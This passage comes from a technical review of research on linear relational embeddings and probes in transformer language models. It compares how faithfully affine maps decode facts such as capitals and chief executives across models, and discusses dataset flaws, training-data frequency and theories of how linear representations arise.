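In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) describe a way of storing facts that would make such maps possible. They divide each subject's vector into blocks, one for each relation, and each block contains a code for the subject's object under that relation. A small MLP selects the block for the relation in the prompt. For any one relation, this selection is a linear map, since it amounts to multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones. They proved that a one-layer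 transformer can store facts this way with vectors whose size grows in proportion to the number of relations, but only logarithmically with the number of subjects. Small transformers they trained on random facts learned a similar solution, in which a subject's vector was roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes. The construction works even if every subject has a different object, so it can't explain why chief executives were so much harder than capitals.

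### Does the model use the map?

The causality test edits the subject's state to find out whether the model relies on what the map describes. Hernandez and colleagues compared this LRE edit with the most direct alternative, replacing the whole state for Miles Davis with the state for Cat Stevens. For the relations they plotted, the edit worked about as well as the replacement at every layer. Writing the object's own vector into the subject's position had different effects, so the LRE edit was doing more than inserting the answer.

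Average causality in GPT-J was 81%, compared with an average faithfulness of 59%. For currencies the scores were 98% and 58%, and even for chief executives the edit succeeded in 31% of cases. An edit can therefore succeed even when the map describes the relation poorly. The edit's target comes from the model's real output for another subject, and the edited state only has to move close enough to that target for the new object to become the most likely one.

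Relations with high faithfulness also tended to have high causality, with a correlation of 0.84. Part of this agreement comes from tuning. Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25 because it made the two scores agree best, and with β = 1 the correlation was 0.58. The correlation also fell to 0.74 when they chose each relation's layer and number of directions to maximise faithfulness instead of causality. The other two models in the study, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, had correlations of 0.85 and 0.83.

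### Where in the network the map works

How faithful the LRE is depends heavily on which layer s comes from. In GPT-J, the LRE for the sport an athlete plays was faithful when s came from layers 7 to 17, but faithfulness fell steeply after layer 17.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a hidden state both represents the current word and helps predict the next one. In their account, prediction dominates in the late layers, and the model discards facts about the subject that aren't needed to predict the next word. They tested this by removing the words that express the relation, so that the prompt became a list such as "LeBron James basketball, Roger Federer tennis". The object now came directly after the subject, so predicting the next word required the fact linking the two. With these prompts, faithfulness kept rising through the late layers.

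Causality often fell at an earlier layer than faithfulness did. By that layer, attention heads have already copied information about the original subject to later tokens, and an edit at the subject's position cannot undo this. So a late layer may have a low causality score because of where the researchers made the edit, even if the map is accurate.

### The same test on a newer model

In October 2026 Rohweder and colleagues repeated the faithfulness test on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. They used the 28 relations whose subjects have names, such as people, companies and countries. The same paper introduces an "entity lens", which predicts these scores without being told the relation. The faithfulness scores, in per cent, for ten of the relations were as follows:

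| Relation | GPT-J (Hernandez and colleagues) | OLMo-3-7B (Rohweder and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Country to language | 88 | 100 |
| Country to capital | 88 | 87.5 |
| Athlete to sport | 76 | 95 |
| Musician to instrument | 59 | 89 |
| Landmark to country | 36 | 80 |
| Product to company | 31 | 68 |
| Person to university | 64 | 59 |
| Country to currency | 58 | 40 |
| Person to father | 7 | 7.5 |
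| Company to chief executive | 6 | 5 |

Seventeen of the 28 relations scored above 60%, compared with ten of the same 28 in GPT-J. The lowest-scoring relations hardly changed. The rerun had an advantage because Rohweder and colleagues chose the best β for each relation, while Hernandez and colleagues used one value for the whole model. Rohweder and colleagues also chose β and the layer using the same subjects they reported scores on, so those scores may be somewhat too high.

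The figure for capitals needs particular care, partly because the dataset has only 24 countries for this relation, so a single country can change the score by four points or more. In another experiment, Rohweder and colleagues tested the map, with a fixed layer and β, on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3 named all 22 capitals correctly, but the map got only 12 right. It got seven of the nine countries that were already in the dataset, but only five of the 13 they had added, which are rarer in text. It repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, and gave "Paris" for Morocco and Ivory Coast and "Geneva" for Switzerland.

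Both studies count an answer as correct if its first token is right, which sometimes makes the test far too easy. OLMo-3 answered the university question with "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a map could score well without identifying any institution. Two relations, presidents' birth years and election years, at first scored 100%. Rohweder and colleagues then noticed that the first token was the space before the number. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74% and 79%. The map failed on fathers even though many fathers in the dataset share a first token with another father, which makes that result more convincing.

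The ranking of relations does not seem to depend on using Jacobians. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, instead fitted affine maps to three quarters of each relation's pairs by ridge regression, which penalises large weights. They then measured how much closer the map brought the remaining subjects to the vectors of their objects. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, this measure correlated with LRE faithfulness at 0.86 to 0.90 across the 28 relations.

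### Leaving out the bias

Paccanaro and Hinton's original scheme used only a matrix. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tested whether Ws alone could map a subject to its object in GPT-J. They turned the word pairs in the BATS analogy test set into prompts and computed W from eight examples, as before.

The map worked better for morphology, meaning changes to a word's form such as plurals and verb endings, than for other relations. On 14 morphological relations, the matrix alone was 90% faithful and the full affine map 95%, compared with 40% and 61% on the other relations. Because a long word can span several tokens, a map that returned only the word's stem could still be counted as getting the first token right. Xia and Kalita also checked for this and found that the map's output consistently favored the full form.

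A smaller test on Llama-7b covered other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the affine map 68%. For the colours of things, the matrix alone scored 19% and the affine map 70%, while adding the bias to s without the matrix scored 45%.

How much the bias contributes matters because b is the same for every subject. It can move the output towards colours in general, or towards common ones, but it can't produce different answers for a banana and a tomato. When Ws alone gives the right word, the information must have come from the subject's own state. By this measure morphology is the best case for a linear map, and the 70% score for colours is partly due to a good default answer. Xia and Kalita did not test causality, so their results don't show that the model itself forms plurals this way.

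### All models or none

The theorem of Marconato and colleagues, by which a linear property holds under suitable conditions in all models with the same predictions or in none, also covers relations. It concerns final hidden states. Write f(s) for the state after a text s, and f(s + q) for the state after the same text followed by a question q. The model represents q linearly if there are a matrix A and a vector a such that, for every text s,

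f(s + q) = A f(s) + a.

In other words, the state before the question already contains the information the model needs to answer it, and one affine map per question extracts that information. The full definition requires this to hold only in a chosen part of the space, such as the directions that distinguish "trumpet" from "guitar".

Now take a second model that gives every next token the same probability as the first, after every text. In the simplest case, where the states and unembedding vectors of both models use all of their dimensions, earlier work had shown that the hidden states g of the second model satisfy f = Mg for some invertible matrix M. Substituting this into the equation and multiplying by M⁻¹ gives

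g(s + q) = (M⁻¹AM) g(s) + M⁻¹a.

So the second model also represents q linearly, with a different matrix. The result holds even if the models don't use all of their dimensions, as long as the linear structure lies in the part of the states that affects predictions.

"All or none" here means all or none of the models that make identical predictions. If one of them is linear for capitals and non-linear for fathers, the others are too. A model's predictions therefore determine which relations are linear in it. GPT-J and OLMo-3 make different predictions, so landmarks can be much more linear in one than in the other without contradicting the theorem. The theorem doesn't cover models that only nearly agree, and no two separately trained models agree on every text. It also doesn't cover the middle layers, where Hernandez and colleagues found their maps.

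### Testing the definition with a probe

*Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) tests a consequence of this definition. If a question is linear, a probe applied to the text alone should be able to reproduce the probability that the model gives each answer when asked the question. For each allowed answer y, the probe has a weight vector w_y and a number b_y, and its probability for y is proportional to exp(w_y · f(s) + b_y).

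They trained the probe to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities q is from another set p:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

The divergence is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, so it is stricter than faithfulness. Suppose the model gives "past" a probability of 0.9 and "present" 0.1, while the probe gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both have the same top answer, so this counts as a success under faithfulness, but the divergence is about 0.23.

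Valer and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B four questions about thousands of sentences: which of 20 languages a sentence is in, what tense it has, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. They trained probes on hidden states from a middle layer and, for comparison, trained others on hidden states shuffled between sentences. The table gives the F1 score, from 0 to 1, for agreement between the probe's top answer and the model's.

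| Question | Llama, probe | Llama, shuffled | Gemma, probe | Gemma, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| Tense | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Fact or opinion | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Llama's probabilities were also close to the probe's, with divergences of 0.02 to 0.10. Gemma was less linear by this measure than by agreement on the top answer. Its tense probe matched the model's top answer as often as Llama's did, but with a divergence of 0.23.

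The probe learns to copy the model's answers whether or not they are right. Llama was slightly worse at telling facts from opinions than a program that always gives the more common answer, yet the probe could predict most of Llama's mistakes. The probe can also pass the test trivially if a model gives every sentence the same probabilities, because the probe's biases alone can match them. Valer and colleagues measured how close each model came to this, on a scale where 1 means constant answers. Gemma scored 0.91 on facts and opinions, so its result for that question means little.

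They also tried LREs on the same questions, but the LREs did about as well as the probe only on truth. The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from thousands of sentences, while the LREs used five examples and a different prompt, under which the models sometimes favoured one answer, such as "Swahili", regardless of the sentence. The probe chose from a list of two to 20 answers instead of a whole vocabulary, which made its task easier than that of the original LREs, and none of the four questions resembles naming someone's father.

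The best layer depended on the question. Probes could predict the models' answers about language and tense from the early layers. For truth in both models, and for facts and opinions in Llama, agreement rose more slowly and peaked in the middle layers. The divergence often increased again in the last layers, but the top answers mostly stayed the same.

Rewording the question made little difference in Llama. Asking about truth with the answers "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" or "Yes/No" gave nearly identical results at every layer. In Gemma, the results differed considerably in the early layers and converged towards the middle. When the question was which language a sentence was written in, asking it in Italian instead of English lowered agreement by about seven points in Llama, and asking it in Italian or Spanish lowered agreement by about 12 points in Gemma. Hernandez and colleagues had also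 found that rewording made little difference for LREs in GPT-J, where four ways of asking for a country's capital gave faithfulness scores between 84% and 87%.

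## Do these maps capture relations, or only properties of the subject?

An LRE that maps "Eiffel Tower" to "France" may capture the relation between a landmark and the country where it stands, or it may only extract a general association with France from the hidden state for "Eiffel Tower". That association would serve equally well for questions about a dish or a surname. Faithfulness can't distinguish these cases, because the map gives "France" in both.

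Every relation is trivially a property of its subject (having Paris as its capital is a property of France), so the dispute is about how specific the maps are. A map for "capital of" should not work for other relations, and it should take Australia to Canberra even though Sydney is larger and more famous.

The subject's state contains the relevant facts before the model processes the rest of the prompt. In "Miles Davis plays the", attention only passes information forward, so the state for "Davis" cannot depend on "plays". Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps worked about as well on states from prompts that contained only the subject's name. They also tried to mislead GPT-J, for instance by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then asking for the capital. Over 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was true in only 2% of cases. The relation's map, applied to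 the state at the last mention of the subject, gave a true top answer in 54% of cases. The map can therefore recover stored information about a subject even when the model outputs a different answer.

### Trying each map on other relations

*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) tested the map for each of 47 relations on the subjects of every other relation. It compared the maps' answers with the true objects instead of the model's own predictions, so its "faithfulness" scores measure accuracy. Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on a different one. Not all of these overlaps were related to meaning. For example, the map from a word to its first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the plain adjective.

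They then built a set of 79 relations, many of them chosen to share a property, and the scores formed blocks. In the country block, the maps from landmarks to countries and from languages to countries worked on each other's subjects. The maps for opposites of adjectives and of nouns formed another block. In a third, the maps only had to copy a name already in the subject, as in going from Fermat's last theorem to Fermat. Scores were zero between blocks with no property in common. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-NeoX-20B showed the same kind of structure as GPT-J.

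The gender block is weaker evidence than it looks, because there are only two possible answers. Maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a personal characteristic or a university degree scored around 65% on one another's subjects, but a map that always gave the more common answer would be right at least half the time. Some groups also differed from what Christ and colleagues had expected. The gender of named people, such as authors and athletes, needed different maps from the gender associated with occupations, and the maps for relations about age did not work on one another's subjects at all.

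They conclude that the maps extract coarse properties, such as "the country associated with this", rather than individual relations. The country block supports this but doesn't prove it. Most landmarks have one obvious country, so a map for "stands in" and a map for "has something to do with" would give the same answers. To tell them apart, we need subjects with two different answers of the same kind, such as a person who was born in one country and lives in another.

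### Forty-seven maps in under a million numbers

A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers, so each matrix W has about 16.8 million entries, and 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced these matrices with a tensor network, which builds all of them from shared parts. The simpler of their two designs amounts to

W = A (u₁T₁ + u₂T₂ + … + uₘTₘ) B.

Here B reduces the subject's state from 4,096 numbers to, say, 50. T₁ to Tₘ are small matrices, in this case 50 by 50, and A expands the result back to 4,096. All relations share A, B and the small matrices, and differ only in the weights u₁ to uₘ, which the network computes from a vector for each relation. With eight small matrices, the whole network contains about 462,000 numbers.

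Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more faithful than maps computed from Jacobians, which averaged 41%. The networks had an advantage, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the dataset's correct answers, while each Jacobian map came from eight examples. The networks did worse on subjects outside the training data. Across the 79 relations they averaged 42%, compared with 30% for a baseline that always gives the relation's most common object, and the baseline beat them on 22 relations.

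Even unrelated relations seem to share some structure. The original 47 relations have little in common, so shared properties can't fully explain the compression. The simplicity of each matrix isn't enough to explain it either. Christ and colleagues also trained a separate low-rank matrix (one that uses only a few directions) for each relation, and these matrices needed more parameters and were less faithful.

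### Maps for unseen relations

The network can also produce a map for a relation it wasn't trained on, if it is given a vector for that relation. Christ and colleagues left 20 of the 79 relations out of training and tested the network on those. For 15 of them, its maps did better than always guessing the most common answer. But the maps were highly faithful only when the new relation was so close to a known one that the two maps were interchangeable. The network had apparently learned to pick a suitable existing map and could not construct a new one.

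The result was very different for arithmetic. The 50 relations were operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", and the subjects and objects were whole numbers. For relations the network had not seen, its maps were 96% faithful on average.

A fixed property of the subject can't explain this score. The network has to map 13 to 19 under "plus 6" and to 10 under "minus 3", so it must use the relation as well. When Christ and colleagues replaced the relation vectors with random ones, the network could still memorise its training examples but did much worse on new ones.

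Christ and colleagues leave the gap between the two results to future work, but suggest that broader generalisation needs a denser sample of relations and a linear structure among their maps. Arithmetic plausibly has both. "Plus 6" lies between "plus 5" and "plus 7", and all the operations vary along a single quantity. If a model placed each number n at n times some vector d, then "plus k" would mean adding k times d, and a few examples would determine the map for every other k. No comparable quantity connects "capital of" to "currency of". The 96% result also doesn't show that GPT-J itself adds this way, because Christ and colleagues trained the maps on correct sums and did not intervene on the model's own calculation.

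### Predicting faithfulness without the relation

If LREs mostly recover what a subject's state already makes prominent, we should be able to predict their faithfulness without knowing the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this with their entity lens. To apply it to Russia, they put other countries into the prompt "X is known for" and compute a Jacobian Jᵢ for each one, from the country's state sᵢ in a middle layer to the final state. With s for the state of Russia, they then calculate

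average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

and apply the unembedding step to the result. This ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the model associates it with Russia in particular. Words like "vodka" and "Kremlin" should rank high, but "Europe" should not if the comparison countries include Spain and Italy.

For 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, they looked up where the model's own answer came in this ranking. The lens had no access to the relation's prompt or its objects. Seven of the relations show the pattern and its exceptions:

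| Relation | Median rank of the answer (approximate) | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| City to country | 3 | 89% |
| Athlete to sport | 17 | 95% |
| Landmark to continent | 270 | 92% |
| Person to occupation | 550 | 71% |
| Person to father | 5,100 | 7.5% |
| Person to university | 24,000 | 59% |
| Company to chief executive | 32,000 | 5% |

The rank correlation between the lens score and LRE faithfulness was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the relations. It rose to 0.78 after Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how many subjects share each object and how common the answer tokens are in general. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people, gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

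The method was less successful in six other models, where the correlations ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. For Qwen3-8B, applying the unembedding step directly to the subject's state predicted faithfulness better than the lens did (0.79 against 0.66). The lens reached 0.66 only after Rohweder and colleagues added a line break before the prompt; without it, the correlation was 0.34.

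The predictions also fail when a relation has very few or very many possible answers. The 947 landmarks share about five continents, so an LRE can choose correctly from weak evidence, even though landmarks are not known for their continents. Faithfulness on this relation was 24 percentage points higher than the lens predicted. For fathers, almost every subject has a different answer, and faithfulness was 38 points lower than predicted. It was also lower than predicted for mothers and chief executives.

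The choice of comparison entities also matters. For 61 French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the comparison set was eight people who were not French, and 665 when it was eight French people, because subtracting the French people's states removed the property being tested. The average of Jᵢs, which involves no subtraction, avoided this problem and predicted faithfulness about as well (0.77).

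These correlations fit the view that a relation is linearly decodable when its answer is already prominent in the subject's state, but they don't show that an LRE uses the same information as the lens.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The entity lens was much worse at predicting which individual facts an LRE would get right. Within a relation, the median correlation was only 0.24, and for some relations it was negative. Rohweder and colleagues traced much of this weak correlation to flaws in the dataset, which also affect the LRE scores.

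One flaw is that first-token scoring made the university question too easy, because 29 of the 69 institutions in the dataset begin with "University". A baseline that always gives the most common full name would not reveal this problem, because no single university is very common. In six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the objects share a first token with another object, and for mothers the share is 61%. The scoring can be too strict or too lenient. "Delhi" counts as wrong for India's capital because the dataset has "New Delhi", while "N" counts as correct for Palau's capital, Ngerulmud.

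Such errors can change a study's conclusions. If Rohweder and colleagues had not corrected the scores for presidents' birth and election years, the lens's correlation with faithfulness would have been 0.42 instead of 0.74.

Models also confuse subjects with better-known namesakes. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the lens's top token for him was "whistlebl", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. The star "rho01 Cnc" produced "machining" and "manufacturing", since CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. A map may fail here because the model represents the wrong subject, and that failure would not show whether the relation is linear.

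A model can also guess correctly without knowing the fact. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, point out that GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood. So when GPT-J correctly names him as the father of one of his real children, this doesn't show that the child's state contains the father's name. If a map fails on such a case, the model may not have stored the fact.

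### Turning a map into directions

Chanin and colleagues used LREs to find directions for properties such as "located in France". They call these directions linear relational concepts, or LRCs, and each one combines a relation with one of its objects. They first compute W and b for "located in" from 20 prompts. Then they run the map backwards from o, the average state for "France":

v = W†(o − b).

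W† is an inverse of W that keeps only W's 192 strongest directions. Scaling v to length one gives the LRC. A city's predicted country is the one whose LRC has the highest dot product with the city's state. An edit meant to make the model place London in France subtracts England's LRC from London's state and adds France's at every layer.

"Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models" compares LRCs with a support vector machine, a standard kind of linear probe, and with the average state of all subjects that share an object.

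| Method | Accuracy, Llama2-7b | Causality, Llama2-7b | Accuracy, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRC | 81% | 78% | 81% | 84% |
| Support vector machine | 73% | 69% | 75% | 76% |
| Average state | 70% | 55% | 73% | 56% |

In GPT-J, the LRCs and the support vector machine differed by a statistically significant amount in causality but not in accuracy. An edit counted as successful if the new object became more likely than the old one, which is easier than making it the top prediction. Chanin and colleagues had to leave out relations such as "capital of", because each country has its own capital and there is no second subject on which to test the direction.

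The LRE's advantage over an ordinary probe seems to come from information that different objects share. When Chanin and colleagues computed the map from a single example, accuracy was 69% if the example's object differed from the LRC's and 31% if it was the same. For example, a German city gave a better direction for "located in France" than a French city did. They don't know why, but suspect that a different object keeps the direction from fitting the example too closely.

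### Where the relation comes in

If a subject's state contains many attributes, something has to select the requested one. In the small transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on random facts, the MLP does this. They froze a trained network and gave the subjects new vectors that encoded entirely different facts. The network could answer many questions about these facts without further training. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the wrong answers were the subject's correct attribute for a different relation.

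In full-sized language models, affine probes showed only that the subject's state contains the attributes. The probes identified the correct object for 53% to 55% of the facts that the models got right, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common object.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the relation a text expressed from the outputs of attention heads just before the model named the object. With five examples of each relation, the probes identified the correct one of five relations about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes used only what the heads had copied from the subject's last token. Guessing would give 20%, so the subject provides some information about the relation, but much of the information comes from the other words. Wang (2024), in *Locating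 and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, found states at the last token of a prompt that express only the relation. Moving such a state into another prompt can change which relation the model applies to that prompt's subject.

An LRE has no separate input for the relation, so W and b must contain it. Rohweder and colleagues tested which of the two does by exchanging parts of maps. They used the 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. They kept the bias b of each map and replaced the matrix part, βWs, with one computed under a different prompt:

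| Source of the matrix part | Correct with the capital bias | Correct with the largest-city bias |
|---|---|---|
| Same relation | 12 | 12 |
| The other city relation | 12 | 8 |
| "The official currency of X is the" | 6 | 5 |
| "X is known for" | 7 | 4 |
| None (bias alone) | 0 | 0 |

The matrix for largest cities produced the largest city in 12 cases with its own bias and the capital in 12 cases with the bias for capitals. A property like "cities associated with this country" can't explain this by itself, because it fits both Canberra and Sydney, and here the bias mostly determines which one is produced. The relation thus works much like the offset in a word analogy, except that a matrix first extracts the relevant information from the subject. The choice of matrix also matters, since the one from the currency prompt worked only about half as well.

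The experiment was small, and Rohweder and colleagues had chosen β after looking at results for some of the same countries. But the swap still worked when they recomputed the biases from 500 random sets of other countries. The original map got an average of 10.7 capitals correct, compared with 9.7 after the swap.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than that relations are linear. The subject's state encodes many attributes linearly, and related questions can share most of the computation that extracts them. Only arithmetic gives good evidence that the relations themselves form a linear family, in which known maps determine new ones. A person's father and mother would be a harder test of whether the bias can select the relation, because the answers are of the same kind and the dataset has both for 748 people. Rohweder and colleagues could not run this test because the map for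 each relation almost never produces the right parent.

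## Why are some relations linear and others not?

A language model can name both capitals and chief executives, but an affine map reliably recovers only the capitals. The maps seem to work when the subject's hidden state already contains the answer. One possible reason it contains some answers and not others is how often the subject and object appear together in the training text.

### Counting facts in the training text

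Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested this on 24 factual relations from Hernandez and colleagues' data. They used GPT-J and two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters. OLMo's developers publish the training text and its order, so researchers can count how often a fact has appeared by any point in training.

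They searched about two trillion tokens for 10,488 subjects and objects, and counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. Earlier work had found that such counts are a good proxy for mentions of the fact, even though a sequence can contain both "France" and "Paris" without stating that Paris is the capital. At eight points in OLMo's training, from 41 billion tokens to two trillion, they computed an LRE for each relation and measured its causality score, which tests edits based on the map. They preferred causality to faithfulness because an early checkpoint often predicts the same token for every subject, and a map can match that prediction without capturing the relation.

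The average number of times a relation's subjects and objects co-occurred correlated with its causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone and 0.59 for object frequency alone. Average causality rose above 90% once subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, when a relation passed this threshold during training made no difference. Relations that had passed it by 41 billion tokens already had good maps at that point. The smaller OLMo model needed more exposure, but three models are too few to establish an effect of size. Some relations also had good maps below the threshold.

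A model can learn which constellation a star belongs to without such a map. With five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but causality was only 44%. A star and its constellation had co-occurred about 21 times on average. The gap was similar for products and the companies that make them. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

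A usable map can also exist before the model has learned most of the facts. At one point in training, the food-to-country relation had a causality of 65% while the model answered only 42% of the questions correctly. Maps computed from examples the model got wrong also worked about as well as maps computed from examples it got right.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to estimate frequencies in the training text from the quality of the maps. They fitted a regression on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. It predicted how often an object appeared to within a factor of ten in 65% of cases, compared with 42% for a regression on the model's probabilities and accuracy. For co-occurrences, it did barely better than always guessing the average. Individual estimates could also be far off. "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training text, but the regression estimated 5,826 from the fact that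 she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the same fact about Prince Harry. Frequency and linearity thus seem much more closely linked across whole relations than across individual facts.

### What would show that frequency is the cause

These results are correlations, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim because they could not afford to retrain the models on altered text. Relations with many co-occurrences also differ from the others in other ways. Many are about countries, which are few and famous, whereas almost every company has its own chief executive. The number of possible answers affects the scores by itself. For eight commonsense relations, the correlation between co-occurrence and causality was only 0.42. Co-occurrence counts are less suitable for these relations because a text can explain what historians do without using the phrase "researching history".

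To test whether frequency makes a relation more linear, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same text, but add sentences linking companies to their chief executives for one of them. A third copy would be trained on the same companies and executives in separate sentences, to control for familiarity with the names. Invented facts would allow a cleaner test. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to 20, 200 or 2,000 mentions and give every group the same number of possible answers. If causality rose with the number of mentions, frequency would be a cause. If only accuracy rose, the correlation would need another explanation. The extra sentences would require almost no additional computing, but each condition would need its own training run.

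Some evidence suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026), 11 models learned new relations derived from ones they already knew. The more linearly readable the original relation had been, the better a model generalised on the new one. The correlations were 0.87 to 0.92, and still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original relation, the numbers of subjects and answers, and the frequency of the subjects. Linear readability therefore reflects something beyond these properties. That could still be co-occurrence, because the controls covered how often the subjects appeared but not how often they appeared with their objects.

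A relation may also look non-linear because it combines several simpler ones. Lu and colleagues tested this on products and their makers by fitting separate maps for car companies and for software and technology companies. These maps brought the output closer to the right object than a single map for the whole relation did, but only by 0.018 and 0.009 in cosine similarity, so the mixture explains little in this case.

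### Why training favours parallel directions

Even if frequency is a cause, it doesn't explain why models represent a well-learned concept as a direction rather than in some other form. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that the softmax and the training procedure together lead models to represent concepts as directions. They describe text in terms of yes-or-no concepts. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" establishes that the next word concerns royalty but not the ruler's sex, which the next word, "king" or "queen", then determines.

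Their first result extends the argument that explains analogies through word statistics, applying it to unembedding vectors. It requires the odds of a female word against its male counterpart to be the same for every such pair, in every text that leaves the sex open. This holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but real text rarely meets such a strict condition.

The other result drops the condition and looks at texts that do settle the concept. After "She is the", the model should give "king" almost no probability compared with "queen". Let v be the difference γ("queen") − γ("king"), let w₁ be the hidden state of a text that calls for a female word, and let w₀ be the state of one that calls for a male word. A simplified version of the training error is

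exp(−w₁ · v) + exp(w₀ · v).

Gradient descent repeatedly changes the numbers a little in whatever way reduces the error fastest. No finite v brings the error to zero, so gradient descent keeps making v longer.

Suppose w₁ = (2, 1), w₀ = (−2, 1) and v = (a, b). The error is then exp(−2a − b) + exp(−2a + b). Raising a always reduces both terms. Raising b reduces one and increases the other, so for any given a the error is lowest at b = 0. Suppose also that "queen" minus "king" starts at (0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" starts in the opposite direction, at (0, −1). If gradient descent takes very small steps, the two vectors are about (4, 0.16) and (4, −0.16) by the time a reaches 4, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. Training on the same texts moves both vectors in the same direction, so their starting points have little effect on where they end up pointing.

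Jiang and colleagues proved that this alignment becomes perfect in the limit if the hidden states stay fixed. If training also adjusts the hidden states, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the concept's direction among the hidden states also lines up with its direction among the unembeddings. This could explain why ordinary angles between vectors often seem meaningful even though, as Park and colleagues pointed out, a model's predictions do not determine them.

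In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarities were all at least 0.97. The evidence from LLaMA-2 was weaker, with similarities well below the simulated ones. Still, the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences was closer to the directions for French–Spanish and similar word pairs than to those for unrelated concepts.

The proofs simplify a great deal. They give each text its own freely adjustable vector instead of passing it through a transformer, and they cover yes-or-no concepts, which are much simpler than relations with hundreds of possible objects. The argument also doesn't explain why the capital relation would be linear and the chief executive relation would not. The alignment may take many training steps, and rarely mentioned relations may not get enough of them. This would fit the thresholds Merullo and colleagues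 found, but neither study tested it.

### Proofs about the last layer, evidence from the middle

Jiang and colleagues' argument, like Park and colleagues' algebra, depends on the softmax, so it covers only the last layer. Lee and colleagues list studies in which probes and steering for sentiment, political perspective, truthfulness and refusal worked best in the middle layers, including one with the best results at layer 15 of 28. Studies that found non-linear representations found them most often in the last layer. A proof about the last layer therefore can't explain the maps that Hernandez and colleagues computed from the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem in the field.

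Part of the answer may be that late layers replace facts about the subject with whatever helps to predict the next word, as Hernandez and colleagues suggested. Ravfogel and colleagues found support for this when they trained a one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages, until it completed 99.4% of a large sample of them correctly. Linear probes on the subject's vector found the right answer 71% of the time before the layer and 52% after it. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the drop to the training task, because the model has to predict the next word at the subject's position, and that word is usually not the answer. This explains why linear structure might fade towards the end of a network, but not how it arises in the middle.

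Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, offer a theory that does cover hidden layers. Their networks learn about objects that vary in shape and colour. The measure of linearity, α, is the cosine similarity between two directions, one from circles to squares among red objects and the other from circles to squares among blue objects. For a simple two-layer network without non-linear functions, α ends training at

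α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y)).

Here νₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, divided by the strength of shape, and ν_y is the same ratio for the outputs the network has to learn. If νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, the square root is 0.5 and α is about 0.33. The directions line up perfectly only if one of the ratios is zero, so by this account a concept can remain partly non-linear however long the network trains.

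Yang and colleagues also found that deeper networks align the directions better, and that non-linear functions weaken the alignment. In Gemma 4, a full-sized language model, removing non-linear steps improved the alignment and helped probes generalise. But the exact results concern two concepts in very simple networks, and they don't explain why linearity peaks in the middle of a transformer and then declines.

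### Facts in the weights or in the subject's vector

Whether a map can recover a fact also depends on where the model stores it. On the associative-memory account, the weights store facts as pairs of vectors, a key for the subject and relation and a value for the object. Let k₁ be the key for "France, capital" and o₁ the vector for "Paris", and let k₂ and o₂ be the same for Japan and Tokyo. The matrix

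M = o₁k₁ᵀ + o₂k₂ᵀ

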